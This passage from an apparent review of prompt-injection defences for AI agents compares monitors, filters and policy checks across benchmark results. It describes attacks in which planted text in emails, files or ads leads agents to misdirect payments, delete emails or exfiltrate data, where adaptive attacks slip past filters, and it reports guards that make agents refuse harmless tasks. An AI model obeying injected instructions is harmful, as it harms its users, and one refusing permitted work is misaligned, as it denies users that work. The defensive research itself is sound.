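Wang and colleagues (not the group that tested household robots) attribute the improvement to reminding the agent of the user's request. After reading several long emails, an agent may lose track of part of what the user wanted. Repeating the request corrects this, and it also makes the last instruction the agent reads the user's rather than the attacker's. No guard model has to decide whether anything is suspicious, so there are no false alarms.

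However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also tested these defences with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Each cell in the table gives the task completion rate without an attack, then the attack success rate, both in percent.

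| Study | No defence | Request repeated | Tools filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 67.1 / 45.7 | 82.9 / 25.4 | 69.7 / 6.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 81.4 / 42.2 | 82.5 / 21.8 | 68.0 / 6.9 |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 83.0 / 57.7 | 85.5 / 27.8 | 73.1 / 6.8 |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 79.0 / 25.2 | 83.7 / 14.1 | 72.4 / 4.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, banking only | 79.2 / 46.5 | 83.3 / 31.9 | 58.3 / 11.8 |

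When the request is repeated, completion is nearly the same in every study, at 82.5 to 85.5 percent, but the undefended agent's score varies far more. Outside the logs Shavit used, repeating the request added only 1 to 5 points. The 16-point gain seems to come mostly from an unusually weak baseline. The other three GPT-4o studies used a larger version of the benchmark, with 949 attacked cases instead of 629, and changes to the benchmark's software may have helped the undefended agent, though this is a guess.

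In all five studies, performance on ordinary work improved and attacks succeeded less often. The improvement in ordinary work was a few points, which is more than most monitors achieve. Attack success fell by roughly a third to a half, but too many attacks still succeed for an agent that handles money.

The gains also largely disappeared on other benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that repeating the request on Agent Security Bench raised completion from 72.8 to 73.7 percent and left attack success at 69 percent. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, completion rose by less than half a point and attack success fell from 56.1 to 52.7 percent. The reminder explanation could fit these results if those agents had less to forget, or if customers revealed their wishes over several messages, so that no single request contained them all. Repeating an unrelated sentence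 of the same length would test whether the content of the reminder matters.

### Why tool filtering looks free in one study and costly in another

In the recomputed logs, tool filtering cut attack success to 6.5 percent without reducing task completion. Completion without attack was 69.7 percent, slightly above the undefended agent's 67.1, and completion under attack rose from 51.0 to 56.1 percent. The injection detector gave similar protection but lowered completion without attack by 25 points.

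In the other GPT-4o studies, the filter lowered task completion without attack by 6.6 to 13.4 points. Across all four studies, completion with filtered tools varied little, from 68 to 73 percent, while the undefended agent's ranged from 67 to 83 percent, so the filter seemed to do no harm when the undefended agent scored low.

One explanation is that when the filter removes a tool that a task needs, the task fails however good the agent is, so a better agent has more successes to lose. Palumbo and colleagues also combined the filter with a repeated request, which helps check this explanation. Task completion without an attack was 73.4 percent with both defences and 83.7 percent with the repeated request alone. Repeating the request can help an agent that has lost track of its task, but it can't restore a tool that the filter has removed.

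The comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues deserves less weight because its rows may come from different runs. Its figures for AgentDojo's built-in defences are close to those in the published logs, but its figure for the undefended agent is 16 points higher.

Yu and colleagues reported the largest loss, 20.8 points, but they tested only the banking suite, with a smaller agent model, Gemma 4 26B. The filter also lowered completion under attack, from 64.9 to 49.7 percent. They explain that the filter chooses tools once for the whole task and so removes some that the legitimate task needs. For example, if a user asks the agent to make whatever changes a landlord's letter describes, nobody can know which tools are needed before reading the letter. A smaller model may also choose tools less well, and the estimate is rough because it is based on only 16 tasks.

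A narrower restriction can block fewer legitimate tasks. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's tools by hand and exempted those that only read the user's own data, such as an email search, because an attacker gains nothing from a search until the agent sends or changes something. When the restriction was a plain list of permitted tools, this exemption cut the share of legitimate tasks blocked from 16.2 to 8.8 percent. The attack success rate, measured at the first step that could do damage, stayed at 9.6 percent.

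But exempting the wrong tool can make the audit less safe. When Shavit also exempted the tool that opens web pages, attack success under the full audit rose from 2.0 to 5.8 percent, because a web address can carry stolen data out. These figures come from replaying old logs. In a live run, an agent might get around a block, which would make the audit less safe, or finish the task another way, which would make the audit interfere less with useful work.

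### Deleting only the planted text

Ordinary documents often contain harmless instructions, so it is hard to delete only the ones an attacker has planted. For example, one AgentDojo email is titled "TODOs for the week", and an agent may need to read the list. Wang and colleagues first trained a filter that was given the tool results but not the user's request. It stopped every attack on AgentDojo by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, but this also removed harmless text, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

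DataFilter therefore reads the user's request along with the untrusted data. Wang and colleagues started with about 19,000 harmless examples, each containing a request and some data. They made three attacked copies of each example by inserting an instruction from another example into its data. The filter, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, was trained like the Aligner to make the correct output, in this case the clean data, as probable as possible. A quarter of its training examples contained no attack, so it also learned to copy clean text unchanged. Early versions sometimes deleted an instruction and then continued with invented text. To prevent this, they cut some passages short and trained the filter to stop where those passages ended.

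When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 79.4 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with DataFilter and 81.4 percent with no defense. The difference is two tasks out of 97, which could be due to chance. Against an attack that presents the injected instruction as an important message, DataFilter reduced attack success from 42.2 to 0.2 percent and raised task completion from 46.7 to 72.5 percent. With PromptArmor, a competing method that uses GPT-4.1 to find and delete injections, completion without an attack was lower, at 72.2 percent, because the method sometimes removed harmless text.

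These results are strong evidence that precise removal can avoid most of the loss of usefulness, though not that it improves ordinary work, where there is nothing to remove. Task completion under attack was still about 7 points lower than without attack. Some of this gap may come from the benchmark, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information the task needs.

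DataFilter's precision also leaves it open to some attacks. In a worst-case test, a language model with information about the defence repeatedly revised its injections, and 83 percent of the attacks succeeded. Some of the successful injections looked like a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter has trouble removing these because it has to keep text that the task needs.

### What over-redaction costs

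Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a similar defence that needs no training. Their Sanitizer is an ordinary language model that is given the user's task and rewrites each tool result to remove the suspicious parts. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, no standard attack succeeded, and the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 50.0 to 69.2 percent. The share completed without attack fell from 83.0 to 74.1 percent, though the margins of error overlap.

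To find out why, Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. In two of them, the Sanitizer had deleted something the task needed. In the other seven, the necessary information was still there, but the agent made a mistake. They conclude that most of the loss comes from the agent's variability. But random mistakes should be about as common without the Sanitizer as with it, and repeated failure on the same task suggests that the rewriting had an effect. Perhaps the rewritten results were harder for the agent to use even when nothing essential was missing.

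A second defence in the same study, the Minimizer, removes private or unnecessary details from a tool call before the tool runs. For the bill, it should keep the account number and drop, say, the user's home address. On its own, it lowered completion without attack to 70.0 percent and still let 18.2 percent of attacks succeed. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined it with the Sanitizer, attack success stayed at zero, but completion fell to 58.4 percent, almost 16 points lower than with the Sanitizer alone.

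On τ-bench, however, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 56.1 percent to zero and raised completion without attack from 51.7 to 59.1 percent. It might help by shortening what the agent reads, since it cut total input to the models by about half on AgentDojo. But with the Sanitizer, the agent completed even more τ-bench tasks under attack (63.9 percent) than without one. An attack shouldn't help an agent, so the scores probably vary by more than the margins Bhagwatkar and colleagues report, which are a fraction of a point.

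### Checking each call against a policy

*NOMOS* checks an agent's actions against a written policy instead of trying to recognize attacks. A person writes the policy in ordinary language, and a language model converts its clauses into rules before the agent starts work. While the agent runs, a simple program checks each proposed tool call against the rules in a few microseconds. The program uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't get a transfer allowed by claiming that the user approved it.

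Such a program will enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. One clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The language model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication. Yu and colleagues therefore compare each rule with the list of tools and repair or reject rules that can't work. When they turned these checks off, 8 of 14 rules for an airline agent and 3 of 5 for a retail agent couldn't work.

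Some bad rules pass these checks. A telecom policy required the agent to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded runs. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests the agent made in successful runs.

On AgentDojo's banking suite, none of the 288 attacks succeeded with the check, compared with 46.5 percent without it. Task completion under attack rose from 64.9 to 67.4 percent, the highest of the five conditions in the sweep, though repeating the request reached 66.0 percent. Without an attack, task completion fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent.

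This loss is four runs out of 48, and its 95 percent interval ranges from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The check refused only three calls in the attack-free runs. Two were the legitimate payment of the December bill, and the third was a refund that the agent had misdirected. The rest of the loss came from runs in which the check refused nothing, so the true loss from the check on this suite may be smaller than 8.3 points.

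On other suites, task completion without an attack dropped much more, by 5.0 points on travel, 22.5 on the office workspace and 76.2 on Slack, where it went from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. Yu and colleagues trace the difference to where the target of an action comes from. People usually name the hotel they want to book, but a typical Slack request is to summarize an article that a colleague posted, so the agent has to find the link by reading messages. An attacker's link also arrives in a message, so a rule that accepts only links named by the user blocks both. The researchers argue that no adjustment within this rule can separate the two cases.

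Palumbo and colleagues ran a broad policy and a narrow one in the same enforcement software, FORGE, which makes the benefit of a more precise rule easier to see. The broad policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The narrow policy checks whether the user asked for the effect of the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.5 percent of the time under the broad policy and 1.7 percent under the narrow one. When there was no attack, the agent completed 32.2 percent of tasks under the broad policy and 57.3 percent under the narrow one. The narrow policy therefore raised completion by 25 points at about the same level of safety, but completion was still 22 points lower than with no defence.

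### When a policy check improves ordinary work

Policy checks have also produced gains with no attacker present. Both teams ran their systems on τ²-bench, a later set of customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a company's rules. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues cut the share of booking changes and other writes that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. Task success rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent with Gemma and from 22.8 to 46.8 percent with Llama-3.3-70B. The increase for Gemma was not statistically significant on a single attempt, but it was when a task counted only if the agent completed it on every one of two, three or four attempts.

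These tasks reward the agent for following the policy, so an agent that makes a forbidden change to a booking will often fail. If the check blocks the change and returns the rule it would break, the agent can try something permitted, as it can with feedback from a guard model. Yu and colleagues found no significant change in success on the retail tasks, where breaking the rules seldom affected the score.

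Palumbo and colleagues got similar results with stronger agents. On the airline tasks, the check raised success from 63.0 to 77.5 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 78.5 to 86.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, but success fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest score without the check and so the least to gain. On the retail tasks, the average for the three models rose by only about one point. A check can therefore make an agent both safer and more useful in ordinary work, but this seems to require a written policy that the agent often breaks and a task that fails when the agent breaks it.

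### Harm that these methods miss

Most of these defences depend on the user being honest. If a user asks the agent to buy a forged passport, repeating the request only reinforces it, a tool filter supplies the tools for the purchase, and DataFilter has no planted text to remove. A policy check can do more if someone has written a suitable rule. The airline rules stop the agent from removing checked bags from a reservation even if the customer insists. But a check on tool calls can't stop the agent from writing something harmful. One travel attack aimed only to make the agent recommend a particular place in its answer, so there was no tool call for the *NOMOS* check to block.

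Agents can also do damage with tools and recipients that the rules permit. In 8 of the 288 attacked banking runs that Yu and colleagues count as fully protected, the agent followed an injected instruction to send money but sent it to someone already in the user's payment history. With Llama as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the user $41,250. No money reached the attacker's account, so attack success remained at zero.

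In a workspace test with the same agent, the check blocked every attempt to send data to the attacker but let the agent delete 37 of the user's emails. The rule allowed deletions whenever the user had requested any change. An attacker might also become a permitted recipient by sending the user a small payment, which would put his account in the transaction history. AgentDojo's attacks can't create new transactions, so the experiment doesn't test this.

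Methods designed for planted text have even more trouble with an agent's carelessness. In *OSGuard*, an agent could erase a whole browser history even though its user was honest, its data was clean, and it had a legitimate need for the tool involved.

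## Whether the gains survive harder tasks and stronger attacks

Most of the joint gains reported under attack come from AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, where the tasks are short and the attacks never change. Researchers disagree about whether a high score there means that the defence is good or that the test is easy. Two benchmarks from 2026 help to answer this. AgentDyn has harder tasks, and AutoDojo adds adaptive attacks, which change to suit the defence.

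### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a named file, anyone can predict from the request that the agent will call one tool to read the file and then another to send the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo just by holding the agent to its first plan.

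It can also score well by discarding every instruction in a tool result, because legitimate instructions are rare in AgentDojo's tool results. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that all such instructions are malicious, but one banking task asks the agent to follow a landlord's notice.

AgentDyn removes both shortcuts. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one legitimate instruction that it finds along the way. The tasks cover shopping, everyday chores, and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Li and colleagues paired the tasks with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attacked cases.

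Suppose the user asks the agent to buy something. At checkout, the shop replies that it has emailed a one-time password to confirm the order. The request didn't mention email, but the agent has to get the password from the inbox to complete the order. If a defence removes the email tools at the start, or treats the shop's message as an attack, the agent can't finish the purchase.

The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Under attack and without a defence, GPT-4o completed every two-step task but only 23.6 percent of those that took more than ten steps.

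Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected came up, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. This change favours usefulness over caution, and in a real product, asking might be the better response.

### Ten defences on AgentDyn

The table shows results for ten defences as percentages. Nine protected an agent running on GPT-4o. The tenth, Meta SecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist planted instructions, so its baseline is the original Llama.

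| Type | Defence | Completion without attack | Completion under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o alone | 53.33 | 55.52 | 37.80 |
| Prompting | Request repeated | 63.33 | 56.13 | 31.17 |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 55.00 | 52.24 | 27.61 |
| Filtering | ProtectAI | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 10.00 | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| Filtering | PromptGuard2 | 60.00 | 20.80 | 27.15 |
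| System rules | Tool filter | 8.33 | 4.91 | 4.22 |
| System rules | CaMeL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| System rules | Progent | 6.67 | 5.83 | 1.69 |
| System rules | DRIFT | 30.00 | 27.09 | 0.83 |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B alone | 10.00 | 6.15 | 11.91 |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 55.00 | 53.35 | 8.98 |

The tool filter looked much better on the easier AgentDojo test than on AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o with the filter completed 68 to 73 percent of its tasks when it was not under attack. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 8.33 percent of its tasks with the filter and 53.33 percent without it. AgentDyn tasks often require a tool that the filter removed at the start.

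The other systems that restrict the agent's actions had similar trouble. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, and the agent completed no tasks with it. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions during the run, but Li and colleagues found that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can approve some departures from it, which helps explain why its completion rate was 30.00 percent rather than zero.

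ProtectAI and PIGuard, small classifiers that look for planted text in tool results, often mistook helpful instructions for attacks. PromptGuard2, a classifier from Meta, did no visible harm when there was no attack. But under attack, completion was 20.80 percent with PromptGuard2 and 55.52 percent with no defence, because the system discards the whole tool result when the classifier finds an injection.

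Spotlighting, which marks outside text with special delimiters, and repeating the user's request both preserved task completion but did not stop most attacks. The 10-point rise from repeating the request is weak evidence of a gain in ordinary work, because it amounts to six tasks out of 60 and completion fell with some other agents, from 60.00 to 56.67 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 30.00 to 16.67 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

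Meta SecAlign is the only defence in the table with a large joint gain, but it changes the agent instead of monitoring it. Its baseline is also strangely low. The original Llama completed 10.00 percent of the tasks, while GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed 46.67 percent. If Llama failed for some unrelated reason, such as badly formatted tool calls, the training may have done no more than fix that problem.

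On AgentDyn, attacks didn't lower undefended GPT-4o's task completion, so a defence couldn't raise it by recovering tasks lost to the attack, as one could on AgentDojo. Some other agents did lose tasks, including GPT-5.1, whose completion fell from 61.67 to 50.04 percent.

With newer agents, most of these defences prevented little harm and still stopped the agents from completing many tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.67 percent of its tasks without a defence, and only 0.87 percent of attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT lowered the attack success rate to 0.19 percent, but it also lowered task completion to 28.33 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the standard attack wording, which would make these agents look safer than they are. But when they wrote attacks adapted to AgentDyn's scenarios, only 3.0 percent succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

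*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate research group, reports a similar pattern. DRIFT was the only existing defence that came close to the paper's own system on AgentDojo, but it did worse on AgentDyn. The paper attributes this to AgentDojo's tasks taking so few steps that an early plan is usually right. In a test of planning effectiveness with GPT-4o-mini, predicting only the next step's tools scored 65.89 percent, while planning the whole task in advance scored 10.17 percent.

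Their system, ActGuard, therefore predicts only the tools for the next step, and it checks an unexpected choice instead of blocking it. It looks for outside text that may have caused the choice, has a language model judge whether that text is an attack, masks only the confirmed passages, and lets the agent choose again. When the agent chooses an expected tool, ActGuard still checks where the arguments came from. Wang and colleagues report that attacks rarely succeeded and that task completion stayed close to its level without attack. *AgentWatcher* (2026) also reports a good result on AgentDyn for its own monitor, with no successful attacks and 48.3 percent of tasks completed without attack. Both results come from the systems' developers.

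### Defences against adaptive attacks

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested many of the same defences against attacks adapted to each one, using three of AgentDojo's four settings and all of AgentDyn. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini in percent. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the standard attack and the second for the adaptive one.

| Defence | Completion without attack, AgentDojo | Completion without attack, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn |
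|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 46.7 | 58.6 / 52.4 | 51.1 / 59.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 41.7 | 12.6 / 33.4 | 21.4 / 36.6 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 25.0 | 0.0 / 28.0 | 6.6 / 14.8 |
| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 1.7 | 7.2 / 15.4 | 8.2 / 19.1 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 6.7 | 8.2 / 7.7 | 15.2 / 12.7 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 18.3 | 2.6 / 6.4 | 3.6 / 7.7 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 43.3 | 6.4 / 4.4 | 2.1 / 2.9 |

A defense's effect on usefulness can depend heavily on the tasks used to test it. In tests by the same research team with the same agent, Progent lowered task completion by 3.5 points on AgentDojo and by 40 points on AgentDyn. DataFilter preserved most of the agent's usefulness on both benchmarks, but more than a third of adaptive attacks on AgentDyn got past it.

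Adaptive attacks regained some success against every filter in the table. PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks on AgentDojo but let through 28.0 percent of the adaptive ones. In a few rows, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one because Ma and colleagues didn't let the attacker reuse an existing attack. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is the fairer estimate of the risk.

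Adaptive attacks also reduced some joint gains. On AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 54.0 percent of its tasks under the standard attack with DataFilter and 40.1 percent with no defence, a gain of about 14 points. Under the adaptive attack, it completed 44.2 percent with DataFilter and 44.5 percent without, so the gain in usefulness disappeared, although DataFilter still made the agent somewhat safer. DRIFT's gain with the same agent shrank from about 15 to 5 points, but ROPE's gain with GPT-4o-mini grew from about 3 to 8 points.

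Attacks also succeeded more often when the agent had to rely more on outside text. On AgentDojo, with no defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43.3 percent of cases when the user's request specified the action and all its details. This rose to 63.9 percent when the agent had to find a detail, such as a payee, in outside text, and to 87.5 percent when the text determined which action to take. The last figure is based on only 24 cases, but the pattern was the same on AgentDyn. Tasks that rely on outside text are therefore easier to attack and harder to defend without blocking legitimate work.

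### How ROPE works

ROPE (Routed Origin Policy Enforcement), which checks where the values in a tool call came from, was the exception on AgentDyn. Its task completion rate was close to the undefended agent's, and few attacks succeeded. The method has one setup step and three steps for each task (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, *ROPE*, 2026).

1. Before the agent goes into use, a language model lists the tools that can change something and their sensitive arguments, such as the payee of a transfer. The developers review the list.
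2. When a request arrives, a second model call, the router, reads the request but no tool results. It sets a rule for each sensitive argument. For example, the value may have to appear in the request, in a message from someone the user named, or in the user's own records.
3. As the agent works, a program labels each piece of tool output by origin. It relies on facts that the platform guarantees, such as an email's verified sender, and ignores what the text claims about itself.
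4. When the agent proposes a call that would change something, the program checks its sensitive values against the rules.

The agent may make the call only if

xₚ ∈ Admₜ(π(f, p)) for every sensitive argument p.

Here f is the tool, xₚ is the value the agent wants to use, and π(f, p) is the router's rule for that argument. For rules about origin, Admₜ is the set of values that appear in full in an accepted source by step t. The rules stay fixed during the task, but the set grows as the agent reads more. The agent can therefore use information it discovers as it works, and the order of its steps doesn't matter.

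In one AgentDyn task, Lily has emailed the user a link to a shared document. The user asks the agent to download the document, summarize it and send the summary to Lily. DRIFT made its plan from the request alone, and the plan contained a guessed address for Lily, so DRIFT refused the real one. ROPE's router identified Lily as a source, the email platform confirmed that she had sent the message, and the agent completed the task.

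A bill stored in a file is harder to handle. Anyone might have written part of the file, so ROPE treats all of it as untrusted, even if the user named the file. ROPE would refuse a payee found only in the file, as the *NOMOS* policy check did, so it would block the first payment to a new gas company.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could have written can never pass a rule about origin. The proof assumes that the platform identifies senders correctly, the user's records start out clean, and the list of sensitive arguments is complete. Rewording an attack can't change ROPE's decision about a given value, because neither the router nor the labelling program depends on the attacker's wording.

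But an attacker may still get the agent to choose the wrong one of the values ROPE accepts. ROPE leaves some arguments unrestricted, such as the text of an email the user asked the agent to write. It may also refuse a value that the agent calculated correctly, because the value doesn't appear in any source.

### Whether ROPE's result is independent

ROPE's favourable result on AgentDyn isn't independent of ROPE's developers. Four of the five researchers who developed ROPE also wrote the AutoDojo paper, and the same person led both projects. Three of them also helped create AgentDyn, so they knew the kinds of tasks a defence would face there.

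The two papers also report different results for ROPE. In the AutoDojo tests, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3 percent of AgentDyn's tasks with ROPE, and 2.1 percent of standard attacks succeeded. In ROPE's own paper, it completed 36.7 percent, and 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded. Without a defence, it completed 46.7 percent in both papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 25.0 percent with ROPE and 36.7 percent without a defence in the AutoDojo tests. ROPE therefore lowered completion of ordinary tasks by between 3 and 12 percentage points, much less than DRIFT did.

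Some of ROPE's advantage may come from a stronger helper model. In ROPE's own tests, the router was Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than the agents it protected, while DRIFT and Progent relied on GPT-4o for their planning and policies in the AutoDojo tests.

The poor results for other defences are easier to trust. Two researchers who worked on AgentDyn, AutoDojo and ROPE had also helped develop DRIFT and PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make those two defences look bad. The ActGuard tests support the finding about DRIFT but didn't include ROPE.

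### Flaws in the older benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the older benchmarks measure usefulness badly even on their own easy tasks. In AgentDojo's bill task, the planted note replaces the items and amounts in the bill. If a filter deletes exactly the note, the bill no longer shows what to pay, and the benchmark counts the task as a failure.

Other tasks have scoring rules that are too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the scoring code checks that the colleague's inbox contains exactly one new message. An agent that sends the right summary fails if it also sends the colleague another message.

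Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed these problems and tested GPT-4o under attack with no defence. It completed 72.19 percent of tasks, up from 60.87 percent before the fixes. In their main tests, the same model completed 83.02 percent without an attack. If the fixes don't affect that figure, the benchmark's problems caused about half of the apparent loss under attack, so defences have less usefulness to restore than it seemed.

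They found a bigger problem with Agent Security Bench, which adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent will use, even if the agent didn't choose them. When they let GPT-4o choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.58 to 9.25 percent without any defence. ToolSafe and TRIAD both had large safety gains on this benchmark. If the agents used to test them would have been as safe as GPT-4o when choosing their own tools, those guards would have had few successful attacks to stop.

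The benchmark's measure of task completion is also weak. The tools return the same fixed text whatever the agent enters, and some agents got full marks by calling every available tool.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues add that an agent scores zero for completion if it ever calls an attack tool. Under that rule, stopping an attack would automatically count as a gain in usefulness. ToolSafe's tests can't have used this rule, because the unguarded Qwen agent's attack success and completion rates under indirect injection add up to well over 100 percent. In many runs, the agent must have both completed the user's task and carried out the attack.

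They also complain that the standard attacks are too weak to distinguish between defences. Many use fixed wording that a language model easily recognizes. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, PromptArmor, which finds and deletes injections, let through 8.0 percent of standard attacks but 75.5 percent once the researchers added stronger ones. Even the rate for their own Sanitizer rose from zero to 30.0 percent.

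### How strong an attacker to assume

Defenders can reply that most agents will never face attacks this strong. AgentDyn's design reflects this view. In AgentDojo, the planted text may appear in the main text of an honest person's website, where a stranger usually can't write. AgentDyn puts it in an advertisement, which anyone can buy.

Ma and colleagues also assume a limited attacker, who sees only whether an attack succeeded and knows neither the defence nor the user's request. They contrast this with a study by Milad Nasr and others, in which the attackers had full knowledge of the defence, ample resources and help from human experts. Those attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences tested. Ma and colleagues think that study shows which defences an attacker can break in principle, while their own gives a more practical estimate.

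The AutoDojo attacker may be stronger than most real attackers. It needs repeated attempts against the same agent, and a company might notice the failures. Some newer agents also resist it without added defenses. On AgentDojo, only 1.8 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding PIGuard lowered that to 0.8 percent, but cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.2 to 47.4 percent.

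This reply is reasonable for a developer who wants to estimate everyday losses, but it doesn't show that the filters are adequate, because even the limited attacker got past PIGuard in 28.0 percent of cases with GPT-4o-mini. Developers could train a filter on the new attacks, but Ma and colleagues point out that the attacker could then adapt again. The reply also doesn't address how well the agent completes tasks when nobody is attacking, and most of the defences that stopped attacks on AgentDyn made the agent much less useful in that case.

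### What a fair test holds constant

A fair comparison needs the same agent model, software, tasks, tools and scoring with and without the defence. The ToolSafe and TRIAD tests differed in too many of these to show why their results disagree. In the ActGuard tests, Wang and colleagues kept the benchmark version, tasks, attack settings and scoring code the same for every defence. The comparison in *AgentWatcher* is weaker because it takes the other defences' scores from the AgentDyn paper instead of testing those defences again.

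When researchers test a stronger attack, only the planted text should change. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) follows this rule in a test on AgentDyn. It also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can carry it out. It keeps only the 82 of 101 successful adapted attacks that left the user's task achievable, which avoids the problem with AgentDojo's overwritten bill.

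The attacker should be free to change the wording for each defence but should get the same number of attempts against each. A fixed wording favours whichever defence recognizes it. Any helper models the defences need should be equally capable, or a better router could be mistaken for a better method.

Repeated runs are also necessary, because each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks is worth 1.7 percentage points. The AgentDyn paper reports that GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard completed 16.67 percent of the tasks, while the AutoDojo paper reports 25.0 percent. Both papers report 46.7 percent without a defence. The two PIGuard results differ by five tasks, which is more than many of the joint gains that researchers report.

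## What monitoring costs in ordinary work

Most runs of most agents involve no attack, so a monitor's effect on usefulness depends mainly on what it does to harmless tasks. In the AgentDyn tests, many of the defences that stopped attacks also stopped much of the harmless work. Some newer guards reduce usefulness far less, but the loss rises sharply when harmless tasks resemble harmful ones.

### Refusals of harmless tasks

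AgentHarm is a hard test of this because each harmless task has the same topic as a malicious one. Sun and colleagues ran the harmless tasks with no guard, with TRIAD's feedback, and with ToolSafe. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks the agent refused, its score on all tasks, and its score on the tasks it attempted. Scores are out of 100.

| Agent | No guard | TRIAD | ToolSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
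| Qwen3-32B | 1.1 / 86.3 / 87.0 | 17.1 / 72.5 / 85.4 | 24.4 / 54.3 / 64.7 |
| Kimi-2.5 | 1.1 / 91.1 / 92.1 | 19.3 / 79.2 / 91.6 | 22.2 / 54.3 / 64.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.0 / 86.1 / 86.1 | 12.5 / 77.4 / 85.9 | 10.2 / 55.4 / 59.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0 / 82.4 / 85.4 | 13.6 / 74.1 / 82.9 | – |

Both systems made every agent they protected refuse more often. Refusal rates were at most 4 percent without a guard and between 10 and 24 percent with one. A refused task scores zero on AgentHarm. With TRIAD, the average score on all tasks fell by 10.7 points, but the average on attempted tasks fell by only 1.2 points. So nearly all of the overall drop came from tasks that the agent refused and could probably have done well.

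ToolSafe lowered agents' scores more, and mostly for a different reason. Its agents scored 22 to 28 points lower even on the tasks they attempted. ToolSafe's software may have failed to recognize some of their tool calls, as it did with most of GPT-5.1's. The five-step limit that may have hurt ToolSafe on Agent Security Bench can't explain the drop, because agents could take 20 steps on AgentHarm.

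TRIAD did much better on tasks that don't resemble harmful ones. Sun and colleagues found that, with no attack present, the agent completed nearly as many of the 51 legitimate tasks from Agent Security Bench with TRIAD as without it. These tasks are closer to everyday work than AgentHarm's, but 51 are too few to detect a small loss.

Turning on the guard's reasoning mode made the agent more cautious but not much safer. Sun and colleagues tested this using Qwen3.5-9B as the guard, without further training. The agent's refusals of harmless tasks rose from 36.9 to 42.6 percent, while its harm score on malicious tasks fell only from 3.9 to 2.8. Training the guard had a bigger effect. With Tri-Guard, which they trained from the same model, the agent refused 17.1 percent of the harmless tasks, but its harm score rose to 9.9.

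### Training a guard to balance its errors

*StepGuard* describes a more direct way to reduce false alarms. It trains a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on groups of synthetic agent runs. Each group contains a run that goes wrong at a known step and two safe runs with the same beginning. In one safe run the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A fourth run uses the same tools for a harmless purpose, so the model can't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

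After this first round of training, the guard judged 91.1 percent of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3 percent of safe ones. The developers then used reinforcement learning with weights that change as training goes on:

w_safe = 1 + λ·max(−Δ, 0)

w_unsafe = 1 + λ·max(Δ, 0)

Δ is the guard's accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, measured relative to a target gap, with small values set to zero. The constant λ controls how strongly the weights respond to Δ. If the guard does worse on safe examples, Δ is negative, and safe examples get more weight in the next update. Another weight corrects for any difference in the number of safe and unsafe examples.

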